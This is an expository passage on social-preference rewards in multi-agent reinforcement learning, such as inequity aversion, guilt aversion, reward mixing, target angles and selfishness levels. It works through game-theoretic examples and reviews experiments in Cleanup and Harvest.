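In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, inequity aversion gives Ann these utilities:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3 | −5α |
| **Ann defects** | 5 − 5β | 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann does at least as well by cooperating when 3 ≥ 5 − 5β, so β must be at least 0.4. This is the same threshold as before, since a β of 0.4 corresponds to a weight of 2/3. If Ben defects, she gets 1 by defecting and at most 0 by cooperating, so she defects whatever her parameters are. With a fixed weight above 2/3, she would cooperate in this case too.

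If Ann and Ben both have a β above 0.4, their game becomes a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Ann then cooperates if she thinks the probability that Ben will cooperate is at least

(1 + 5α) / (5α + 5β − 1)

With α and β both at 0.6, a player must be at least 80% confident that the other will cooperate before cooperating is worthwhile. Raising α to 2 increases this threshold to about 92%, because it increases the penalty for being exploited. Within Fehr and Schmidt's limits, the threshold never falls below two-thirds, so even very inequity-averse players need a good deal of trust in each other to cooperate.

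The formula can also predict that cooperation collapses in larger groups. Fehr and Schmidt show that under some conditions a single selfish player can lead everyone else to contribute nothing to a public good, even if the others care a lot about equality. The prediction changes when players can pay to punish each other. Players with a high α are willing to do this to bring down a free-rider who is ahead of them, and a few such players can be enough to make a selfish majority contribute.

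### From payoffs to reward traces

The formula compares final payoffs, whereas a learning agent collects rewards one at a time. If Ann picks an apple at step 10 and Ben picks one at step 14, a comparison at each step would put Ann ahead at step 10 and Ben ahead at step 14, although they are even. Hughes and colleagues solved this by giving each agent a running total of its recent rewards, called a trace:

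eᵢ(t) = γλ × eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here rᵢ(t) is the agent's reward at step t, γ is the usual discount factor, and λ is a number the designer sets. Since γλ is below 1, old rewards gradually fade from the trace. The agent then learns from this reward:

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

The first term is the extrinsic reward, and the two penalties are intrinsic rewards. Hughes and colleagues gave each agent its own neural network and let it see every other agent's trace at every step. They got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

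A β of 0.05 can't be compared directly with the 0.4 that Ann needed, because the two numbers are on different scales. If γλ is 0.95, an apple adds 1 to the agent's trace when the agent eats it, 0.95 one step later, 0.90 the step after that, and 20 in total. If the agent stays ahead of all four others throughout, its penalties for that apple add up to 0.05 × 20 = 1 (ignoring discounting), which equals the reward for eating it. If the trace faded more slowly, the penalties would exceed the reward. On the same assumptions, with an α of 5, an agent loses 5/4 × 20 = 25 points in penalties when another agent that is ahead of it eats an apple.

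### Guilt in Cleanup, fines in Harvest

Agents without inequity aversion did not reach a good outcome for the group in either game. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean the river, groups of five agents averse to being ahead did much better. Two of the five consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned a high total reward without needing fines. Aversion to being behind did not help in this game.

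In Harvest, where apples grow back only near other apples, the results were reversed. When all five agents were averse to being ahead, the group did slightly better than the plain learners. Aversion to being behind helped much more, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined the others when they took too much, so they learned to take less. Each fine reduces the group's total reward by the value of 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues call the result grossly inefficient and compare it to laboratory games in which people also spend heavily on punishing each other.

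They explain the difference by what each game requires of an agent. In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its penalty by cleaning, which makes apples grow for the others. Fining a free-rider doesn't make cleaning any more attractive to it. In Harvest, an agent has to leave certain apples alone, and how far ahead it is depends on the constantly changing layout of apples, so the penalty is a poor guide to which apples to leave. A fine, by contrast, penalizes the agent while it is stripping a patch.

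A simplified short-run model in the same paper shows why Cleanup needs several guilt-prone agents. Suppose that each defector gets *d* points and each cooperator a smaller number *c*, and that a share *s* of a large group is cooperating. A defector is ahead of the group average by *s*(*d* − *c*), and its penalty is β times that. Cooperating is immediately better only if β*s* is above 1. So β must be above 1, and even at β = 2 more than half the group must already be cooperating. With Ben, a β of 0.4 was enough because Ann's cooperation gave him 3 points at once. An agent that goes off to clean gives up apples now, while the others get theirs later, so at first it is like the person throwing a dollar away. A penalty that builds up in a slowly fading trace can be large enough to make the agent clean anyway, even if the parameter is only 0.05.

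The penalty for being ahead also works only if the group already contains some cooperators. Hughes and colleagues argue that groups in Cleanup happen to start out with several. In Harvest, agents start out defecting, so an agent that fines others has many defectors to fine. Hughes and colleagues also admit that their guilt-prone agents are "quite exploitable", since selfish agents in the same group can eat the apples that the others' cleaning produces.

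Inequity aversion may help mainly because the penalty comes early. A learning algorithm struggles to connect stripping a patch in Harvest with damage that shows up much later. Hughes and colleagues tested this by delaying the intrinsic reward. In Cleanup, the benefit of aversion to being ahead disappeared. In Harvest, agents with an aversion to being behind learned to police the others effectively only if the penalty arrived while the others were overeating. This is good evidence that the formula works partly as a training signal that makes short-term learners act as if they could see far ahead, whether or not they have come to care about equality.

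A simpler experiment with two agents in separate rooms tested the two terms separately. In one game, all the apples started in one agent's room, and that agent could press a button to send its uneaten apples to the other. Agents with an aversion to being ahead pressed the button much more often than selfish agents, although they could only lose apples by doing so. In another game, the poorer agent could press a button that destroyed the richer one's remaining apples. Agents with an aversion to being behind pressed it, although they gained no apples.

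### Guilt about letting someone down

Hughes and colleagues describe the β term as a simple model of guilt. In psychological game theory, however, guilt is about disappointing someone, which is different from being ahead of them. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives learning agents a penalty of this kind:

guilt = −θ × max(0, φ − the partner's actual payoff)

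The number φ is what the agent thinks its partner expected to get, and θ sets how sensitive the agent is to guilt. To calculate φ, the agent needs beliefs about what the partner will do and what the partner thinks the agent will do. If Ann believes that Ben will cooperate and that he trusts her to do the same, φ is 3. Defecting would leave him with 0 and be worth 5 − 3θ to her, so she cooperates if θ is at least 2/3. If she thinks he expects her to defect, φ is 0 and she feels no guilt about taking 5 points to his 0. The β term would penalise her equally for defecting in both cases.

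In either version, the designer has to choose the size of the penalty, usually by trying several values and keeping the one that works best. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to estimate it from human data instead. In the public dataset they used, 40 people in a brain scanner chose between a safe payoff and a 50/50 lottery, sometimes only for themselves and sometimes for a partner as well. In other rounds, the partner chose for both. Every two to four rounds, the participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more a partner's bad outcome lowered this rating when the participant had made the choice than when the partner had. They used the difference, 1.118, as the guilt weight *w*.

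They then trained two agents on a similar lottery task, in which the agents took turns choosing for both over 20 rounds. An agent that chose the lottery lost *w* times the amount by which its partner's payoff fell short of the lottery's average payoff. They compared their weight with three others:

| Guilt weight | Safe choices | Total return | Gap between the agents' returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% | 22.7 | 2.55 |
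| 0.5 | 15.0% | 20.4 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 20.1 | 1.78 |
| 1.118 | 45.9% | 18.4 | 1.55 |

People choosing for themselves and a partner took the safe option 48.4% of the time. The agents with the calibrated weight came closest to that rate and had the lowest total return of the four.

I don't think this shows that the calibration works. Mehta and Shah call the weight neurally grounded, but they estimated it entirely from the happiness ratings and the record of outcomes. An earlier study of the same participants had linked the guilt effect to the left anterior insula, but Mehta and Shah did not use the brain scans. Their estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with values from about −13 to 16. They report that the estimate is not statistically significant (p = 0.44) and treat it as a prior guess.

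Another problem is that the weight measures rating points per bad outcome in the happiness data but multiplies a shortfall in payoff in the agents' reward. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have given a weight of about 0.11. The match with human choices may therefore be luck. The lottery typically pays about 15 points more or less than its average, so raising the weight from 1 to 1.118 adds less than a point to the expected penalty for choosing it. Each condition also had only one training run, so the difference between 39.8% and 45.9% could be noise. Measuring the size of a social penalty in people is still a reasonable idea, but it would need a more precise estimate and a common unit.

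### Equally poor

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose retested Hughes and colleagues' agent with a newer learning algorithm in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (October 2026). They chose each agent type's settings using three training runs, then trained it from scratch in eight new runs. These agents could see the whole map, unlike those in the original experiments. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

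| | No social term | Inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, five agents: group total | 248 ± 198 | 964 ± 107 |
| Cleanup: poorest agent | 5 | 96 |
| Harvest, seven agents: group total | 211 ± 2 | −1,935 ± 4,576 |
| Harvest: poorest agent | 28 | −771 |

The Cleanup result held up. The total was almost four times as high, and the poorest agent was much better off. The benefit shrank in larger groups, with the total falling from 820 with three inequity-averse agents to 345 with seven. The Harvest result did not hold up. Its total was negative, which is only possible if agents fine each other heavily, and the very wide interval suggests that this went very badly in some runs and not in others. An aversion to being behind gives an agent a reason to fire at anyone ahead of it, including an agent that is not overeating. The two studies differ in group size, algorithm and what agents can see,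 so it is hard to say which difference made the fines destructive.

When Mohamed and colleagues set a strong penalty on being ahead in Cleanup, the agents stopped eating apples. An agent can reduce its lead by helping the others or by earning less itself, and earning less is easier to learn. Fehr and Schmidt's limit on β rules out earning less just to reduce a lead for a person who cares about final payoffs. But a penalty that builds up in a trace can exceed the reward for eating an apple, and then the agent does better by not eating it.

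Equality is therefore a poor sign that a group is doing well. In Harvest, the seven agents with no social term got about 30 points each, and the poorest got 28. They ate their apples at step 46 on average in a 1,000-step round, so they stripped the orchard almost at once. The inequity penalties for such a group would be close to zero. In the formula, 30 points each and 100 points each differ only in the agent's own reward, which is what led the agents to overeat.

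A trace records only past rewards, which is part of the trouble. An agent that has just cleaned the river seems far behind, even though apples will soon grow for it too. Mohamed and colleagues added an estimate of each agent's future reward to its trace. In Cleanup, this doubled the total reward of inequity-averse agents that estimated the others' rewards instead of observing them. But when each agent could see only a 15-by-15 window, as in the original experiments, the same addition made cooperation collapse, because estimates from a partial view could show reward gaps that did not exist.

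Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, also replaced past rewards with expected future ones, and changed the formula as well. For two agents, theirs is

utility = (α × own return^ρ + (1 − α) × other's return^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where α is now the weight on oneself. At ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values of ρ penalise gaps between the returns. With equal weights and ρ = −1, for example, returns of 8 and 2 are worth 3.2, returns of 5 and 5 are worth 5, and returns of 1 and 1 are worth only 1. As long as returns are positive, the utility never rises when either agent gets less, so an agent has no reason to destroy apples or to envy another. Wei and colleagues report higher totals and more equality than with inequity-averse agents in both Cleanup and Harvest.

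### Comparing rewards, and seeing them

Subtracting one agent's trace from another's only makes sense if a point means the same thing to both. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which it doesn't. One of two prisoners gets five extra years for an earlier conviction, whatever happens. If that prisoner betrays the other, who stays loyal, the betrayer serves five years and the loyal one three. By the raw numbers, the loyal prisoner is ahead and should feel guilty.

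Demir and colleagues ran the game Harvest with ten learning agents, five of whom got 0.5 points per apple and five 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents fell so far behind that their penalties outweighed the rest of their reward, and they stopped moving. The high-reward agents ate the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues then rescaled each agent's reward trace to run from 0, the lowest value it had reached so far, to 1, the highest. They also gave agents with more influence on the game a larger penalty, and let agents learn about the others' traces from those they could see. With these changes, both groups cooperated and fought less. But under the rescaling, a low-reward agent at the top of its range counts as equal to a high-reward agent at the top of its own, even though it has a third of the points. This is a reasonable standard of fairness if the difference in reward is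 unavoidable, but less so if the low-reward agents were treated unfairly to begin with.

Even when rewards are comparable, each agent has to know what the others' rewards are. Fehr and Schmidt's players could work out one another's payoffs because everyone in the experiments knew the rules. Hughes and colleagues gave each agent the others' reward traces. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) objects that agents that depend on this information can't be trained independently. The information is easy to provide in a simulation but rarely available outside one. Mohamed and colleagues point out that manufacturers of self-driving cars have no reason to share their cars' objectives with one another. Any method that adds other agents' rewards directly to an agent's own reward needs the same information.

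## Mixing others' rewards into an agent's own

Inequity aversion compares agents' rewards, whereas reward mixing adds them together. The designer trains an agent on a weighted combination of its own reward and other agents' rewards, so that an apple for someone else is worth something to it too. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, used this form for two agents:

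utility = (1 − *m*) × own reward + *m* × partner's reward

At *m* = 0 the agent is selfish, at 0.5 it counts both rewards equally, and at 1 it cares only about its partner's. The equivalent weight on others is *a* = *m*/(1 − *m*), so an *m* of 0.5 is an *a* of 1. Other researchers set *a* directly. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), for example, *a* ranges from −1, for an agent that values harming others as much as helping itself, to 1.

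### How much trust a hunter needs

Peysakhovich and Lerer, who were at Facebook, studied the Stag Hunt, where the obstacle to cooperation is mistrust. Two agents can each hunt a stag or forage for mushrooms. Catching the stag takes both of them, and foraging is safe. Here is an example, with the agent's payoff first:

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
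| **Agent forages** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to hunt, and also for both to forage. Suppose an agent thinks its partner will hunt with probability *p*. For a selfish agent, hunting is worth 4*p* and foraging is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so it hunts if *p* is at least 2/3.

An agent that weighs both payoffs equally values mutual hunting at 4, mutual foraging at 2, and either mismatched outcome at 1.5. Hunting is then worth 4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) and foraging 1.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so the agent hunts if *p* is at least 1/6. For any *m*, the threshold is (2 − 3*m*)/3. At *m* = 2/3 the threshold is zero, so the agent hunts whatever it expects its partner to do.

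The threshold falls this far because a lone hunter still helps its partner, who gets 3 points instead of 2. If a forager always got 2, equal weighting would only halve the threshold, from 1/2 to 1/4, and the agent would need an *m* of 1 to hunt whatever its partner does.

Peysakhovich and Lerer connect the threshold to learning. Each agent starts with a belief about its partner, does what is best given that belief, and revises it after seeing what the partner does. If both agents' beliefs start above their thresholds, both hunt, become more confident as a result, and keep hunting. If both start below, the agents settle on foraging. The table shows how often each case would arise in the example if starting beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

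| | Both start by hunting | Both start by foraging | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two selfish agents | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| One selfish, one with *m* = 0.5 | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| Two with *m* = 0.5 | 69% | 3% | 28% |

In the last column, the outcome depends on which agent changes its mind first.

### When only one agent is prosocial

A designer often controls only one of the agents. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that this can be enough in a Stag Hunt, because mutual hunting is the only stable outcome once either agent's *m* is high enough. The prosocial agent always hunts, and its selfish partner learns to hunt too, since hunting with it earns 4 points and foraging earns 3. The prosocial agent ends up with 4 points instead of the 2 it might have had, so even a designer who cares only about that agent's points has a reason to make it value its partner's.

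Their experiments mostly used an *m* of 0.5, because at that level an agent gives up points only when doing so raises the combined total. In the simple two-player game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, although neither arrangement guaranteed mutual hunting. Mutual hunting was harder to achieve in larger groups. When five agents formed a star, with one in the middle playing against each of the others, making the middle agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone would hunt. When all five played against one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence.

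In a third game, five players each chose an effort level, and the lowest effort determined how much everyone received. Groups coordinated poorly on the highest effort even when all five agents were prosocial. As with the lone hunters discussed earlier, an agent that raises its effort alone usually benefits no one, so caring about the others gives it no reason to go first.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained agents on small gridworlds, where hunting takes a sequence of moves. In one game, an agent could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured and gave both agents 2. Making one agent prosocial helped, because agents moving at random often came across mature plants, and an agent easily learns to wait if its partner does. In another game, a stag chased the nearest agent and cost it points unless both agents stepped on it together. Making one agent prosocial helped little in this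 game, because early in training the agent being chased kept meeting the stag alone, so even a prosocial agent learned to run away from it.

The result depends on the partner being willing to follow. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner has no reason to, and Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that it may exploit the prosocial agent, as Ben exploited Ann when her weight was 0.8 and his was 0. They also note that in any game, if an agent has little influence over what others earn, mixing in their rewards mostly adds noise and slows its learning.

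### A target for the split

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, took the idea of an angle from the psychologists' measures. They gave each agent a target angle, the split of reward between itself and others that the designer wants it to prefer. The agent compares this with the reward angle, which describes the split that actually occurs:

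reward angle = atan (mean reward of the others / own reward)

utility = own reward − *w* × |target angle − reward angle|

The reward angle compares the agents' reward traces, which Demir and colleagues calculate with the same formula as for inequity aversion. The angle is 0 degrees when an agent gets everything, 45 degrees when rewards are equal, and 90 degrees when the agent gets nothing while others get something. The number *w* sets how strongly the agent is penalized for missing its target angle.

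McKee and colleagues give the targets in degrees but do not state the unit of the distance. Their values of *w* suggest that it is radians. They tried several values with groups of agents that all had a 90-degree target and kept the ones that gave the highest total reward, which were 0.1 in Cleanup and 0.2 in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with the apples in separate patches. At *w* = 0.2, an agent that misses its target by 45 degrees loses 0.16 points per step if the distance is in radians, but 9 points, the reward for nine apples, if it is in degrees.

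Take an agent in a group of five with a target of 75 degrees. It has just eaten an apple, which brought its trace to 4, and the other four have an average trace of 3. Its reward angle is atan(3/4), or 36.9 degrees, which is 38.1 degrees (0.665 radians) from the target. At *w* = 0.2, its utility for this step is

1 − 0.2 × 0.665 = 0.867

If the agent had left the apple alone, its trace would be 3 and its reward angle 45 degrees, giving a utility of −0.2 × 0.524, or −0.105. Eating is much better on this step, but it also raises the penalty by 0.028. If nobody earns a reward afterwards, that increase persists, because all five traces shrink by the same proportion and the angle stays the same. After about 35 such steps, ignoring discounting, the added penalties would cancel out the reward from the apple.

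### Ann and Ben with a target angle

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows that the target angle does not mean what its number of degrees might suggest. The last two columns show what each outcome is worth to Ann, with the distance in radians.

| | Ann's and Ben's payoffs | Reward angle | Ann's target is 45° | Ann's target is 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 45° | 3 | 3 − 0.79*w* |
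| Only Ann cooperates | 0, 5 | 90° | −0.79*w* | 0 |
| Only Ann defects | 5, 0 | 0° | 5 − 0.79*w* | 5 − 1.57*w* |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 45° | 1 | 1 − 0.79*w* |

With a target of 45 degrees, Ann's reward is reduced whenever the payoffs are unequal. If Ben cooperates, she does better by cooperating when *w* is above 2.55. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and less than 0 by cooperating, so she defects however large *w* is. In this game she has the same preferences as an inequity-averse player who minds being ahead as much as being behind. Two players like her, with a high enough *w*, are again in a Stag Hunt.

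With a target of 90 degrees, cooperating with a defector is better once *w* is above 1.27, and cooperating with a cooperator is better once it is above 2.55. Above 2.55, Ann therefore cooperates whatever Ben does. Between the two values the game is Chicken, as it was for moderate weights on others. (These values are far above the 0.1 and 0.2 of the gridworlds, but there the agent pays the penalty at every step and not once per game.)

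An agent with a target of 0 degrees is mildly competitive, although McKee and colleagues call it individualistic. Its penalty grows whenever the others' rewards rise relative to its own, so it would prefer them to earn less. Only an agent with *w* = 0 is indifferent to the others.

The reward angle also ignores the size of the rewards, as McKee and colleagues note. Ann's penalty is the same at 1 point each as at 3 points each, so only her own reward gives her a reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. With a 90-degree target, the penalty vanishes if the agent has nothing and the others have a tenth of a point each, but not if it has 1 and they have 10 each. The agent is penalised for having a large share, however well or badly off the others are. Taken literally, the formula also gives two agents that have each lost 10 points an angle of 45 degrees, just as if each had gained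 10, because the ratio is 1 in both cases.

### Projection in place of a penalty

Two years later, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, kept the target angle θ but changed how it enters the reward:

utility = own reward × cos θ + mean reward of the others × sin θ

The two rewards are a point on a graph, θ is a direction, and the utility is how far the point lies in that direction. The formula is again a linear mix, in which the others' reward has weight tan θ relative to the agent's own. An agent at 0 degrees is now exactly selfish, one at 45 degrees weights both rewards equally, and one at 90 degrees counts only the others' reward.

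In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann's thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 become angles of 14 and 34 degrees. At 45 degrees she now cooperates even with a defector, which she would never do under the penalty. So two agents that researchers both describe as having a social value orientation of 45 degrees can respond to a defector in opposite ways if their rewards use different formulas. Neither scale matches the slider angle, on which a person who weighs both payoffs equally can score anywhere from 37.09 to 52.91 degrees.

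The change also makes the size of the rewards matter again, since 3 points each is now worth three times as much as 1 point each. It removes *w* and any doubt about units. Because the formula adds rewards up, it does not need a trace to compare rewards that arrive at different times. McKee, Bai and Fiske do not give these as their reasons. They mention only that the new version parallels a model of human preferences that Donald Griesinger and James Livingston published in 1973, and they do not compare the two versions experimentally. The projection no longer rewards equality for its own sake.

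They trained agents on Coins, a game in which two players of different colours collect coins of both colours. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Under the projection, taking such a coin is worth cos θ − 2 sin θ, which is negative above about 27 degrees. The results were consistent with this. Agents at 0 degrees took every coin they could, and the two players' combined score stayed around zero. Agents at 45 degrees learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they learned not to take the other player's, and the combined score rose markedly.

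In the first of three studies, 101 participants played with both kinds of agent. They rated the 45-degree agents as much warmer and preferred them as partners. Some also took these agents' coins and said afterwards that they felt bad about it. In the third study, the warmer a participant found an agent, the more likely they were to choose another round with it over playing alone. Giving weight to a person's outcome can therefore make an agent a more welcome partner but also easier to exploit.

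### A mix that favours equal returns

A linear mix of rewards does not penalize one agent doing all the work. For example, two agents in Cleanup might either share the cleaning and get 50 apples each, or let one clean while the other eats 100. Each might put a weight of 0.3 on its own reward and 0.7 on the other's. Wei and colleagues chose these weights for their altruistic and fairness preference, the formula with the exponent ρ, which they set to 0.2 in Cleanup.

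| Own return, other's return | Linear mix | With ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 0 | 30 | 0.2 |
| 50, 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0, 100 | 70 | 16.8 |

An agent with the linear mix would rather clean all day and get nothing than share. With the exponent, sharing is by far the best of the three outcomes.

During training, Wei and colleagues combine the agents' returns, the discounted sums of their future rewards, into one number. They use it in place of each agent's own return to update the policy and to train the critic, a network that predicts the return from a given state, so an agent that cleans now gets credit for the apples that others eat later. Because fractional powers do not work for negative numbers, Wei and colleagues calculate gains and losses separately and subtract the losses from the gains.

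The paper, which has a 2022 conference header but appeared online in July 2026, compares the method with older ones. In the main Cleanup test, two agents played with a cleaning beam that failed half the time, making it hard for one agent to keep the river clean alone. Wei and colleagues trained each type of agent ten times.

| | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Group reward per step |
|---|---|---|
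| Selfish | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |
| Equal linear mix | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Altruistic and fairness preference | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |

Agents with the equal mix cleaned almost as much in total as the new agents, but one agent did all of it, and the group got far fewer apples for the effort. When the beam always worked, both new agents cleaned in six of ten runs, while the equal mix still always produced one cleaner and one eater.

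This comparison changes both ρ and the weight on the other agent, which is 0.5 in the equal mix and 0.7 for the new agents. Wei and colleagues also varied each separately in Cleanup. Putting more weight on the other agent increased the amount of cleaning, but agents that put almost no weight on themselves again split the work and the apples unevenly. Lowering ρ from 1 to −0.2, which strengthens the preference for equality, had no significant effect on the amount of cleaning but spread it more evenly.

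In Harvest the new agents earned 0.72 per step, against 0.58 for the equal mix and 0.49 for selfish agents, but this result comes from a single random seed. Nearly all of the gain came from the weight on the other agent. Varying ρ between 1 and −1 made no significant difference in groups of five, probably because agents that strip an orchard together are about equal anyway. The agents also rarely fined free-riders, so they would have little defence against a selfish agent in the group.

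### Estimating what others get

The 2025 work on inferring altruism assumes that agents can observe one another's rewards, on the grounds that this is reasonable among individuals who know each other well. Mohamed and colleagues reject this assumption in their October 2026 paper, because people can see what happens to someone else but not how rewarding it is for them. They had each agent judge the others' situations by its own experience, which they call self-reference.

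Each agent trains a small model to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next. It then applies this model to the observations and actions of every other agent. If it has learned that reaching an apple gives 1 point, it can recognise the same event when another agent reaches one. The social term stays off for the first 20,000 steps, while the model learns. An agent that settles into cleaning might forget what eating an apple is worth, so it also keeps its past rewarded moments and continues to train the model on them.

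The estimates can enter learning in two places. The first version adds a social term to the agent's reward, as in ordinary reward mixing. The second leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent assigns credit to its actions, so the designer sets a social preference without writing a utility function. The learning algorithm normally scores an action by how much better things went afterwards than the agent's critic had predicted, and makes high-scoring actions more likely. In the second version, the agent also runs its critic on the other agents' observations, scores how much better or worse things went for them than predicted, and adds a multiple of their average score to its own. Mohamed and colleagues point out that this doesn't correspond to maximising any fixed objective.

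They tested both versions with a plain concern for the others' average outcome, with a projection onto an angle, and with inequity aversion. One of the three games, Escape Room, is almost a pure test of altruism. Each agent can stay put, pull a lever or stand at a door. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1 point, and if at least half the agents pull it at once, everyone at the door gets 10. With five agents, the best possible total is 17. Agents with no social term never learned to pull the lever. Agents that saw the others' true rewards and valued them reached 17. Agents that used estimates of those rewards in assigning credit averaged 15.7, and inequity-averse agents that used estimates along with a prediction of future reward reached 17.

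The table gives the results for Cleanup with five agents and Harvest with seven, averaged over eight runs.

| | Cleanup: group total | Cleanup: poorest agent | Harvest: group total | Harvest: poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No social term | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Concern for others, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Concern for others, estimates added to reward | 1,512 | 0 | −1,604 | −522 |
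| Concern for others, estimates used to assign credit | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates added to reward, with prediction | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

In Cleanup, the estimates were about as useful as the true rewards. When either was added to the agent's own reward, the agents divided the labour in the way the linear mix allows. In the groups with true rewards, the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. Using the estimates to assign credit reduced this inequality but did not remove it. Only the inequity-averse agents shared both the cleaning and the apples about equally, but their total was about 12% lower.

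In Harvest, the estimates of others' rewards were poorer because the 50-point penalty for being hit by a beam dominated what the reward model learned. When agents added these estimates to their own rewards, the average total was −1,604 with a very wide margin of error, which again points to heavy fines in some groups. Using the estimates to assign credit worked better. When such an agent strips a patch, its critic gives a lower value to the other agents' positions, and that action loses credit. These agents ate their apples at step 195 on average, compared with step 46 for agents with no social term.

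Part of that gain may have nothing to do with the other agents. As a control, Mohamed and colleagues used a projection at 0 degrees, which changes the scale of the agent's own reward and gives no weight to anyone else's. In Harvest, this control raised the total from 211 to 302, and the poorest agent got 31, more than with any of the social preferences. The credit method's total of 416 is higher, but its margin of error overlaps with the control's.

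The credit method also held up better when agents could see only the 15-by-15 window around themselves. Its total did not drop in Cleanup, and in Harvest it earned several times as much as agents with no social term. It weakens as groups grow because each agent averages over all the others, so its effect on any one of them counts for less.

An agent that uses its own rewards to estimate those of others will misjudge agents with different tastes. Mohamed and colleagues tested this in Cleanup by making apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents. Agents that estimated others' rewards still shared more evenly than agents given the true rewards, and earned a similar total. But in every group, with or without the true rewards, the agents that valued apples more got about as many apples as the others, so the test could not show how much harm a wrong estimate does. The method also can't handle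 the harder case, in which other agents are rewarded for different events altogether. Agents don't have to share their rewards, but during training each one receives everything the others observe and do, which may also be private. Two car manufacturers that won't share their cars' objectives may not share their camera footage either.

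## Choosing the value and spreading it across a population

Inequity aversion, reward mixing and the target angle each require the designer to choose a number, usually by trial and error. If the game's payoff table is known, the designer can instead calculate the smallest value that makes cooperation stable.

### How much concern a game needs

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a multiple of the group's total payoff to each player's own:

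utility = own payoff + α × total payoff of all players

Suppose each player's payoff is increased by α times the group's total payoff. (This α is unrelated to Fehr and Schmidt's.) The selfishness level of a game is the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest possible total is also a Nash equilibrium. It equals what a player gains by leaving that outcome divided by what the group loses. In Ann and Ben's prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation has the highest total, 6. If Ann switches to defecting, she gains 2 points and the total falls by 1, so the selfishness level is 2/1 = 2. Because the total includes Ann's own payoff, an α of 2 counts her points three times and Ben's twice, which is the weight on others of 2/3 that she needed before. In general, the weight on others is *a* = α/(1 + α).

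The level stays the same if all payoffs double or if everyone gets an extra point, but it changes with the size of the group, and not always in the same direction. If cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives every other player 3, the weight needed on each other player's payoff is 1/3 with two players and 1/12 with five, because cooperating helps more players in a larger group. If players instead pay into a common pot, which the organiser doubles and divides equally, the weight needed is 1/3 with four players and 0.49 with 100, because contributors get back less of their own money as the group grows.

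Most of the learning experiments used the average of the others' rewards, which changes these figures. Giving 3 points to each of the other players raises their average by 3, so the weight needed on the average is 1/3 for any group size. In the doubled pot, the weight needed rises from 1 with four players to 49 with 100, so a value that works in a small group may be far too low in a large one.

For some games the selfishness level is infinite. In Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, each player takes a share of a resource and earns that share times the fraction that remains. The total is highest when the players take half between them. If Ann and Ben each take a quarter, Ann gains 0.0024 by taking another 0.01, while the total falls by only 0.0001, a ratio of 24. For an extra 0.001 the ratio is 249, and it keeps growing as the extra share shrinks, so no finite α is enough.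 Ann would keep to a quarter only if her weight on Ben's payoff were exactly 1, the same as the weight on her own.

A designer who accepts a result close to the best can use a much lower weight than the selfishness level implies. If both players put a weight of 0.8 on the other's payoff, then in the only equilibrium where they earn anything, they take 53% of the resource between them and get 99.7% of the best possible total payoff. Two selfish players take 67% and get 89%.

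In a Stag Hunt, the level is zero because hunting together is already an equilibrium, but selfish players may never reach it.

### The smallest transfer that is enough

In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) set a stricter standard, under which cooperating must be the better choice whatever the others do. They also replace the intrinsic reward with a contract under which each player keeps a share *s* of their points and divides the rest equally among the others. The largest *s* that meets the standard is the game's symmetrical self-interest level.

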